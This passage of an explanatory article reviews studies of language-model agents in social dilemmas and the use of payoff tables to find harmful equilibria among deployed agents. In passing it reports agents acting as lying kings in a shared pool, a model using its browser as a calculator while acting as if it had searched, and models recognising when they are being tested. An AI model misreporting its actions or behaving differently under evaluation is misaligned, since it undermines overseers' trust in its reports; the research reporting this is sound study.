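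In mixed groups, the result depended on the number of poor forecasters. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs. With three or four, it collapsed after about a month, because overfishing had depleted it before the first discussion.

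### Whether greed pays on this lake

A selfish agent in GovSim has good reason to limit its catch. If four agents catch 10 tons every month and the fifth catches 11, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tons, and the group empties the lake in the sixth month. The fifth agent catches at most 66 tons in total. It would have caught 120 tons over the year by taking 10 a month like the others.

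Overfishing does benefit an agent in some situations. An agent that knows it is in the last month gains by taking everything. It also gains from overfishing if the others cut their own catches to save the lake, as the better models sometimes did in Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups. If the others are about to empty the lake anyway, the best response is to take as much as possible now. A collapse in the first month, before anyone has spoken, could therefore result from mistrust as well as bad arithmetic.

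Foresight may not make it worthwhile to pay into a public good, a common fund whose benefits everyone shares. Suppose 64 players can each pay 1 unit into a fund that doubles the money and splits it equally. A player who pays gets back 2/64 of a unit, or about 0.03, from their own payment. If nobody reacts to what this player does, paying loses them money however far ahead they plan.

### An agent with more power than the rest

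The five agents in GovSim have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an earlier economic experiment in which one participant has more power than the others. Four copies of a model withdraw money from a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The remainder doubles after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent that withdraws z dollars earns z/3 + P/4, where P is the amount left after everyone has withdrawn.

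In the equal version, all four withdraw at the same time, up to $30 each. A boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king tells the others how much is in the pool before they withdraw, and may lie. Survival rates over five runs per model were:

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | o3 | Average of six models |
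|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Boss | 100% | 100% | 40% | 47% |
| King | 100% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| King who may lie | 60% | 0% | 20% | 13% |

The king can easily destroy the pool, but doing so early is unprofitable. If the other three withdraw $15 each, $75 remains. A king that takes it all earns 25 only once. A king that takes $15 earns 5 from the withdrawal and 15 from the remaining $60, for a total of 20 in every round and 240 over the game. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool never survived past the first round. In two runs that Borah describes in detail, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a selfish king with foresight would.

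Borah also reports an efficiency score, which is misleading here. A dollar left in the pool pays the group a full dollar each round, while a withdrawn dollar pays a third of that, so the group earns the most by withdrawing nothing. But the score uses $60 of withdrawals per round as its ideal. So in the equal version, GPT-4o scores 0.81 and GPT-5 scores 1.00, although the GPT-4o group earned more (1,052 against 925).

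### Longer memory

Language-model agents can cooperate less when they see more past rounds, even though a longer record should help them tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one. *The Memory Curse* varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Seven open models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Cooperation fell as the record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or higher throughout in the other ten.

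Some of the declines were steep. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. Gemma-3-12B's rate in a trust game fell from 51.2% to 9.5%, and its payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Results were usually poor with no history too. Where cooperation declined, it had typically peaked at five rounds of history or fewer.

The incentives were the same at every history length, so greater rewards for defection can't explain the decline in cooperation. *The Memory Curse* suggests that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that the conflict continues because the record of both stays in the prompt for many rounds. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, which supports this explanation and shows that the record's content matters,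 not just its length.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about the long term. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although all the examples came from one of them. Because 98% of the examples ended with a decision to cooperate, the model may simply have learned to cooperate, which weakens the result as evidence for the value of foresight.

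In the main experiment, all players had the same history length. A payoff table would also need games that pair short-history agents with long-history ones, since a company might gain by giving its agent a longer history than its rival's, even if both companies would do better with short histories.

### Contributing whatever the risk

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must raise enough money to avert a disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that all the players lose whatever they have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

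Cooperation benefits this group only when the risk p is above one half, and the group then does best by paying exactly 120. Below one half, it does best by paying nothing. If everyone pays the equal share, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at 90%. Paying nothing is an equilibrium at any risk below 100%, and meeting the target exactly can be an equilibrium only if p is at least one half.

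Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five vendors: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of identical agents, four models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk level. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where contributions are lost. When told in the prompt that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk.

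When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet they kept contributing about the same amount. This failure differs from GovSim's because these agents could work out the better choice but did not act on it. It also makes their cooperation fragile. In groups that mixed two models, when one agent failed to contribute in the last round, a group whose other members gave exactly their equal shares often missed the target.

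Huynh and colleagues then treated each model as a strategy in an empirical game. They estimated payoffs for every pair of models, with one model filling one to five of the six seats and the other filling the rest, and simulated a population whose members imitate higher earners. In a population of six agents, who all played in one group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30, who played in randomly formed groups of six, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

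For example, suppose the risk is 90% and five players pay 20 each while the sixth pays nothing. The pool holds 100, so the group misses the target. The free rider keeps 4 on average and the others keep 2. Anyone who compares earnings only within this group will copy the free rider, although every player would have kept 20 if all had paid. In a larger population, players can also see successful groups in which everyone kept 20.

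### Written strategies that spread by imitation

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study larger groups. They have a model write each strategy in words and then translate it into a Python program, which avoids a model call for every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game for each of two dispositions. Collective prompts specified an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and Selfish prompts specified an individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish one.

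The programs play 20 rounds of one of three games. With n players, of whom c cooperate, the rules are:

| Game | A cooperator | Payoffs in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | pays 1 unit into a fund that doubles | everyone gets 2c/n, and defectors also keep their 1 unit |
| Collective risk | gives up 1 unit to prevent a disaster | everyone gets 2 if at least half cooperate, and defectors also keep their 1 unit |
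| Common pool | harvests half as much as a defector | from a stock S, cooperators get S/2n and defectors get S/n; the remaining stock regrows |

Players see only how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, not which ones. A typical Collective program written by Claude cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the others do. Below that level, it cooperates with a probability that falls to 25% as fewer of the others cooperate. A typical Selfish program written by GPT defects in the first and last rounds, and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated.

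In the common-pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" behaved more like the Selfish strategies than like the other Collective ones for all three models, so that label was unreliable.

Willis and colleagues first mixed Collective and Selfish programs written by the same model in groups of up to 256. In the public goods game, welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the Collective share fell to about 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was Selfish, largely because those programs often cooperated in the first round. But in the common-pool game, groups of 64 Gemini programs reached only half of the possible welfare even when all were Collective.

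They then let strategies compete. Each of 512 simulated users starts with a model and a disposition. In every generation, users play in at least four randomly formed groups, and each compares payoffs with one other user chosen at random. User i copies user j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, and β, which sets the strength of selection, is 1. The probability is 50% if both earned the same, 52.5% if the other user earned 0.1 more, and 73% at the largest possible gap. Success therefore gives a strategy only a slight advantage in each generation, but the simulation lasts 2,000 generations. A user who copies takes over the model and disposition and draws a new program of that type. Each user's model and disposition also have a 0.25% chance of random replacement.

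Averaged over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, the results were:

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. In the collective-risk game, the total is lowest when contributions just miss the threshold. On this scale, a group of 64 in which nobody contributes has a welfare of 24%, so the 23% in the table is no better than universal free-riding.

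Greedy play benefits a player much more reliably in the large groups. Contributing 1 unit to the public fund returns 0.50 units to the contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, if each of the others contributes with probability one half, a player's contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% of the time in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, a player who defects for one round while everyone else cooperates gains 2 units immediately. The damage to the stock later reduces that player's payoff by about 0.7 units in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64.

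These numbers alone don't explain why cooperation lasts in small groups, since a player there would still gain by defecting if the others never reacted. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups consist entirely of Collective players by chance, and that the success of these groups spreads the disposition. Their robustness check is evidence against this, because the Collective share in the public goods game stayed at 40% when they raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which averages out lucky groupings. A more likely reason is that players in small groups can influence one another. One extra cooperator raises the cooperation rate that another player sees by 33 percentage points in a group of four, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 64. Programs that respond to that rate will rarely change their behavior because of a single player in a large group.

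### Group size, game or selection rule

Earlier results were more hopeful. Willis and colleagues took the method of writing strategies before play from the 2025 study *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, which used a two-player game. A 2026 extension to models from several providers found that a cooperative bias persists in populations of 12.

Group size is the best-supported explanation for the difference. The 2026 study of large groups kept the models, programs and imitation rule the same and changed only the group size, and welfare fell in all three games. An agent that retaliates in a two-player game punishes only the player who defected, but in an anonymous group of 64 it punishes all 63 others, most of whom may have cooperated.

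However, a larger group also lowers each player's return from contributing, because the public fund doubles the money regardless of how many people share it. Multiplying contributions by 32 in groups of 64 would separate the two effects, since each unit would return 0.50 to its contributor, as it does in groups of four. If cooperation survived, the low return would explain the collapse, rather than the number of players.

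The game also matters, since the Collective share in groups of four ranges from 18% to 56% across games. But it can't be the whole explanation, because every game has a much worse outcome in large groups. Selection strength matters less. Willis and colleagues varied selection strength, β, from 0.25 to 4, and large groups still had worse outcomes, although they did not try a different kind of imitation rule.

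Small population size probably doesn't explain why cooperation persisted among 12 agents, since the smaller population in Huynh and colleagues' study favoured low contributors. They also found that a larger population can help cooperation. This doesn't contradict the collapse in groups of 64, because they enlarged the population but kept six players in each group.

The models and prompts also differ between the two-player and large-group studies. A direct test would be to run the newer programs in pairs. The fund would then have to multiply contributions by less than 2, because at 2 a player gets back each unit they contribute and loses nothing by cooperating.

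### Rules that make cooperation pay

When selfish play is rewarded, one remedy is to change the rules of the game. *CoopEval* compares four kinds of rules, which it calls mechanisms, in four social dilemmas with two or three players. The six agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The agents are prompted to maximise their own points. Without a mechanism, all of them except GPT-4o, an older model, defected almost every time.

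Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. The other two mechanisms are easiest to explain with the fishing game, where each boat earns 10 if both hold back and 4 if both overfish.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, by a rule that everyone knows in advance. It could hold back when both companies delegate and overfish when only one does. If both delegate, they earn 10 each. If one stops delegating, it faces overfishing and earns at most 4. A contract transfers money between the players. If a company that overfishes must pay the other 3, overfishing while the other holds back earns 9 instead of 12, and holding back while the other overfishes earns 5 instead of 2. Holding back is then the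 better choice whatever the other company does. In *CoopEval*, the agents propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

The next table gives average payoffs over the four dilemmas, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | not computed |
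| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | not computed |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The right-hand column comes from a game in which users choose the model that represents them. *CoopEval* runs every combination of models to fill in the payoff table, then starts with equal shares of the six models and lets those that earn more than average become more common over 1,000 steps. Reputation has no such table because an agent's partners change every round, so its payoff doesn't correspond to a fixed combination of models.

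Selection favours cooperation only when a mechanism rewards it. Without such a mechanism, selection eliminated the more cooperative agents. GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games, earned −13% in this setting, less than if everyone had defected. When a mechanism did reward cooperation, selection removed agents that cooperated unreliably. Under mediation, for instance, GPT-4o's payoff against the final population was 25%, compared with 100% for Gemini without reasoning.

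The best model in a mixed population may owe its lead to others' mistakes. Under contracts, when all models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, which is possible only if contracts transfer money from other players. Claude was sometimes too generous and earned 56%. After selection, the gap narrowed, with Gemini at 100% and Claude at 80%. A user who chose a model using the first figures would overestimate Gemini's advantage in a market where other users also choose well.

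Reputation worked poorly because the agents didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. More information about past partners reduced cooperation, and so did a longer record, much as in *The Memory Curse*.

*CoopEval* ran each combination only three times and had at most three players in a game, so it doesn't show whether contracts or mediators would keep cooperation from collapsing in a group of 64. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. A population of mostly defectors might never leave that equilibrium, but the selection process started with equal shares of six models, several of which were already willing to cooperate.

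## What an equilibrium of the table says about deployed agents

In *CoopEval*, selection led to cooperation under contracts and mediation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium under both. An analyst who reports only the result of selection leaves out the most damaging outcome. Analysts have to search for that outcome deliberately, and they need several further assumptions to apply it to deployed agents.

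### Searching for harmful equilibria

The analyst should first state whom an outcome would harm and how to measure the harm. On the lake, overfishing harms the owners, and their joint profit measures it. If the players are sellers, the harm falls on customers, whom the payoff table leaves out, so the simulator also has to record something like the prices they pay.

The choice of welfare measure can also change which equilibrium counts as the worst. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* describes a family of welfare measures that runs from the total payoff to the payoff of the worst-off player. An outcome in which a king empties a common pool may look tolerable if judged by total payoff but terrible if judged by the worst-off player's payoff.

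The next step is to list every equilibrium. In the fishing table with the Restrained (R), Greedy (G) and Conditional (C) prompts, C earns more than R whenever the rival might choose G, so no equilibrium combines R with G. That leaves three kinds:

| Equilibrium | Each company earns | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, or C mixed with R, with R at most 5/7 | 10 | 20 |
| C with probability 1/6, G with probability 5/6 | 4.17 | 8.33 |
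| G alone | 4 | 8 |

The maximum-entropy rule selects an equal mixture of C and R, with a joint payoff of 20. The analyst should also report mutual G, which is also an equilibrium but gives the owners a joint payoff of only 8. A reader who saw only the first result would think the three prompts harmless.

Sampling error can hide the worst equilibrium. The true payoffs against G are 4 for G and 3 for C. If the estimates are 3.4 and 3.6, C appears to do better, and neither mutual G nor the mixture of C and G is an equilibrium of the estimated table. The worst equilibrium then has a joint payoff of 20 instead of 8, although no entry is off by more than 0.6. *Computational and Data Requirements* describes the general problem that two games with similar payoffs can have very different extremes. Including near-equilibria in the search fixes this. A company at mutual G would appear to gain only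 0.2 by switching, so any sensible tolerance would keep that profile in the results.

### How a population reaches each equilibrium

An equilibrium matters more if many starting points lead to it. The standard tool is the replicator equation, which describes a large population whose members meet at random and gradually move to strategies that earn more:

growth rate of a strategy's share = its payoff − the population's average payoff

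Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner apply it to a payoff table for three types of program. They draw a triangle whose corners are populations of a single type, and show the direction in which the population changes at each point.

On the lake, let r, g and c be the shares of boats that use R, G and C. R earns 10 − 8g, C earns 10 − 7g, and G earns 12r + 4g + 5c. Subtracting the average from C's payoff gives

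growth rate of C = g(6c − 1)

As long as some boats are greedy, C therefore spreads if its share is above 1/6, and the greedy boats eventually disappear. If its share is below 1/6, C shrinks and the greedy boats take over the lake. The threshold is the same whether the other boats use only G or a mixture of R and G. If every combination of starting shares were equally likely, 25/36 of them, or about 69%, would lead to restraint. In practice, starting shares depend on what vendors ship as the default, and a default without retaliation could put C below 1/6 from the beginning.

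Restraint can also erode after the population has reached it. When no boat is greedy, R and C both earn 10, so C has no payoff advantage to maintain its share. If C costs slightly more to run, because the agent has to read the rival's past catches, owners have a reason to switch to R. Once R's share is above 5/7, a newcomer with G earns more than the boats already there.

The effect of a few greedy newcomers on the lake depends on how common R is. With 80% R and 20% C, the greedy boats multiply until they make up about a quarter of the population. Meanwhile C gains on R, and the greedy boats then die out, leaving a population of half C and half R. With 90% R and 10% C, the same few boats ruin the lake. Before they arrive, every boat in both populations catches lightly and earns 10, so an analyst can't tell from the catches whether restraint is safe and needs to know which agents the boats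 use.

### One vendor advising many players

These calculations assume that each owner chooses alone. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, by Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, the vendors choose instead. Each vendor advises its clients so as to maximise their combined payoff, as in the earlier fishing example, and the clients always follow the advice.

In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. A lone defector gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with −5. One vendor guides 90% of the people in each role and the other guides 10%. The only equilibrium is for the large vendor to recommend cooperation and the small one to recommend defection. The large vendor's clients mostly meet each other, so recommending defection would mostly hurt them. The small vendor's clients also mostly meet the large vendor's clients, who cooperate. The small vendor's clients average −0.4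 and the large vendor's average −2.3, both better than the −4 they would get if each person chose alone.

The same thing happens on the lake when only R and G are available. A vendor then gains from recommending restraint if it guides more than a quarter of the boats. With shares of 90% and 10%, the large vendor's clients earn 9.2 and the small vendor's earn 11.2. Three vendors of equal size would all recommend restraint and every boat would earn 10, while five would all recommend greed and every boat would earn 4. For two sellers with the same payoffs, concentration among vendors would therefore raise prices without any agreement between the sellers.

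The result depends on what the vendor wants. A vendor may want its clients to earn more than its rival's clients, perhaps because customers compare products. Such a vendor recommends greed whatever its share, because a greedy boat earns 2 more than a restrained one in any population of R and G. The result also depends on which strategies are available. If the large vendor recommends C, the small vendor no longer gains by recommending G, because its clients earn 4.9 with G and 10 with C.

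In other games, a vendor's large share can help its clients. When a prize goes to whoever picks the majority's action, the larger vendor's clients do better. In a ten-role game that rewards groups of exactly four, Shaki and colleagues find an equilibrium in which a vendor guiding four roles earns 12.25 per client, compared with 9.998 for a vendor guiding five and 0 for a vendor guiding one.

Shaki and colleagues prove that vendors who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. The main difficulty in the proof is that a vendor can see that too many people defected but not whose clients they were. To address this, vendors take turns making random test moves, which reveal whether the vendor under inspection could have caused a deviation by itself. The theorem covers both restraint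 on the lake and high prices in a market, so it gives little basis for predicting which will occur. Shaki and colleagues present their work as theory about a possible future and make no claim about current deployments. They also leave open what happens when users switch vendors.

### Prompts and payoffs on the Amu Darya

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, by Shi, Frantz and colleagues, tests how much a prediction depends on the method of simulation. Nine farming households live along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Each year they decide how many fields to irrigate. Upstream households take water first, and what remains flows into a lake where households can also fish. Shi and colleagues simulated 100 years with the same ecological model and four ways of choosing actions:

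- In the procedural model, coded rules set the number of fields from past yields, savings and expected water.
- In the generative model, a language model plays each farmer and picks the number.
- In the naive game model, a language model first turns the situation into games between farmers and then picks a strategy in each.
- In the expert-guided model, a human designer replaces those games with payoff formulas, and a conventional solver computes the equilibrium.

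The four methods produced very different histories. Upstream households could keep farming under the procedural, generative and naive models. Downstream households fished for some periods under the procedural model but went deep into debt under the naive one. Under the expert-guided model without a tax, all households except the three furthest upstream were in debt by about the tenth year. When that model included a tax on water use, every household both farmed and fished throughout.

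Shi and colleagues also compared prompts with payoffs as ways to change behaviour. They gave three language models altruistic, balanced or rational prompts. In the expert-guided model, they instead subtracted a tax from the upstream farmer's payoff:

tax = τ · (own fields + neighbour's fields) · own fields

Some of the household budgets after 100 years were:

| Simulation | Poorest household | Richest household | Households both farming and fishing |
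|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, DeepSeek-R1, rational prompt | −7,133 | 2,850 | 0% |
| Generative, DeepSeek-R1, altruistic prompt | −1,204 | 1,638 | 6.0% |
| Naive game, gpt-oss-20b, rational prompt | −895 | 2,872 | 3.2% |
| Naive game, gpt-oss-20b, altruistic prompt | −3,122 | 2,138 | 0.7% |
| Expert-guided, no tax (τ = 0) | −246 | 3,310 | 6.3% |
| Expert-guided, τ = 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
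| Expert-guided, τ = 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

The poorest household ended in debt in all 18 combinations of language model, prompt and method. Shi and colleagues report that, for all but one model, altruistic and balanced prompts consistently left the poorest household better off than rational prompts did. Their figures contain more exceptions, including the altruistic gpt-oss-20b farmers above.

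They conclude that payoffs shape behaviour more effectively than prompts. The comparison only supports a weaker claim, because the tax acts on a solver that always finds the equilibrium, while the prompts act on language models. A fairer test would be to describe the tax to the language-model farmers and see whether they irrigate less. They might not. When Manoranjan and Gaikwad showed payoffs to agents that kept their personas, the agents still never reached the equilibrium in the 12 games where it required acting against the environment.

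The experiment better supports a warning against relying on a single simulation. Someone who had run only one of the four would have made a confident prediction about the river, and the other three would have contradicted it.

### Missing strategies and wrong payoffs

The naive model did so badly partly because it never chose zero irrigation. The language model typically reduced irrigation to a choice between "high" and "low", and it never treated "low" as zero when it had to pick a number from 0 to 10. As a result, farmers kept paying for fields they could not water.

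Any equilibrium of the table can break when someone adds a strategy the table left out. Suppose someone writes a fishing prompt that behaves like C until the last season and then overfishes. It earns 10.5 against C, so mutual C is no longer an equilibrium. If two boats with the new prompt earn 9.5 each and C earns only 9 against it, the population can settle on the new prompt, with a joint payoff of 19. That is only 1 less than the owners earned together under mutual C. Analysts therefore have reason to ask how much harm a new strategy does as well as whether it breaks the old equilibrium.

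A table also doesn't need strategies that users can't deploy. If companies choose among three finished products, a table of those three covers their options. The objection that strategies are missing is much stronger for firms that write their own prompts. In that case, an analyst can invite submissions from people who would profit from a better strategy, as the trading competitions did.

Wrong payoffs are a separate problem. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) gives the same bound as the sampling guarantees. If every entry in the table is off by at most ε, a player can gain at most 2ε more by switching strategies than the table shows. But ε also has to include simulator errors, which running more episodes won't reveal.

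It is more practical to calculate how large the payoff errors would have to be to change the conclusion. Mutual G remains an equilibrium as long as each entry is off by less than 0.5, because G earns only 1 more than C against a greedy rival. If the authorities impose a fine of more than 1 for overfishing and the simulator omits it, the harmful equilibrium exists only in the table. Mutual C is much safer from G, which earns 5 less than C against a rival playing C. But R earns exactly as much as C against that rival, so the smallest error in R's favour is enough to start the drift that eventually lets G invade.

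### Messages, model updates and users who don't notice payoffs

Deployed agents can often write to each other, but many simulated games accept only a move. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, acknowledge that their games without free conversation underestimate both the agents' abilities, such as persuasion, and the risks. Messages are likely to increase cooperation, as the title of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) states, and overuse of the lake rose when Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion. A table without messages may therefore be too pessimistic about the lake. It may also understate the harm to customers in pricing games, because conversation could help sellers keep prices high. Running the likely equilibria with and without messages would show the direction in which the result changes.

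Model updates can quickly make a table obsolete. Luo and colleagues could not rerun the original pricing experiment because the vendor had withdrawn the model, and a new model from the same family may play quite differently. Mammadli and colleagues ran ten open models in five games, including Chicken, in which each player can dare or back down and both lose badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. These versions differ in size and are not successive releases, so they are only indirect evidence about updates. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) more directly compares older and newer models in the same product line.

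An analyst doesn't have to rebuild the table after each update. The analyst can add the new version as a strategy and pair it with itself and with the agents in each reported equilibrium, which will usually show whether those equilibria survive. If the vendor retires the old version, so that everyone has to update, the analyst should also remove the old version's rows.

The assumption that users choose agents by payoff is harder to defend. Willis and colleagues simulate hundreds of agents and assume that users tell each other which model and attitude they use and roughly how satisfied they are. Satisfaction may be a poor guide to earnings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in four parallel markets. One market was real and ended with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each participant had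 an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Opus 4.5.

For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The participants hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales, which suggests that some choices an analyst treats as different strategies barely differ in practice. The participants were volunteers at the company that makes both models, so other markets may work differently.

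Firms can measure payoffs better than a person selling a snowboard can. If prices of comparable goods have a standard deviation of $10, it takes about 110 sales with each agent to detect a $2.68 difference between agents. A household will never make that many sales, but an online retailer might make them in an hour. Even with that many sales, learning from payoffs may not find the best agent. Mammadli and colleagues tested programs that choose a model each round and learn from the results. The best of them, a simple statistical method called Thompson sampling, earned less than the best single model in a game about production quantities. Each program played each opponent in only one run of 300 rounds, so the ranking is uncertain.

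The assumption is therefore most plausible for firms with many similar transactions. For households, the agents' actual market shares are a better reference than the equilibrium.

### Simulated agents compared with deployed ones

The most careful comparison of simulation with deployment concerns a single assistant. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies and compared them with the rates after release. The full study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

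Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts also cover, compared with 54% for those prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was a factor of 21. It predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

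This is encouraging for simulation in general, but it doesn't carry over directly to payoff tables. Williams and colleagues regenerate one reply at a time. In a market, each reply changes what the rival does next, so a small error in the first round can lead to a different price war in the tenth. An analyst could still borrow part of the method by starting episodes from real negotiation records instead of invented ones.

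Real records would also help because models often recognise tests. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A prompt that states two firms' payoffs and asks for a move looks much like a textbook exercise, and the agent may give the textbook answer. Agents also become suspicious in richer simulations. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents represent the employees of an office, some agents suspected they were being evaluated, and another 11% treated their surroundings as simulated but did not suspect an evaluation.

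The evidence on groups of deployed agents is thinner. *Form Without Function* (2026) studies Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, and describes a gap between what agents do there and the promise of earlier sandbox experiments, in which agents organised events and formed relationships. The comparison is imperfect because the sandbox agents had goals and memories, whereas the Moltbook agents ran on a minimal loop of instructions and kept no memory between sessions. It does show that a result for one scaffold may be weak evidence about agents deployed with another.

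*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a repeated social dilemma on a network. The groups of agents matched people's overall level of cooperation, but individual agents followed different rules and varied less than people did. Rules that produce the same level of cooperation now can respond differently when a greedy newcomer joins, so a matching total does not show that two groups would behave alike after such a change.

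None of these studies compares a computed equilibrium with what deployed agents later did. Until someone does, it is safer to read an equilibrium as a stress test than as a forecast. Williams and colleagues distinguish a stress test, which examines how a model behaves in situations that may be rare, from a forecast, which estimates how often something will happen. As a stress test, mutual G means that owners choosing among these three prompts, under these payoffs, can end up ruining the lake, and that none of them can then profit by stopping alone. That is enough reason to make C the default or to fine overfishing. The equilibrium doesn't give the probability of ruin, which also depends on the starting shares, how quickly owners switch and whether they notice what they earn.

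Even when used as a stress test, the table needs accurate payoffs and realistic agents, because a harmful equilibrium caused by a simulator's mistake is no warning about the real lake. A table without harmful equilibria also doesn't show that deployment is safe. An analyst who wants to claim more can fix predictions before seeing the outcome, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. For a payoff table, the analyst would predict the share of firms that will use each agent and the profits they will make, then compare those predictions with the market's actual figures a few months later.
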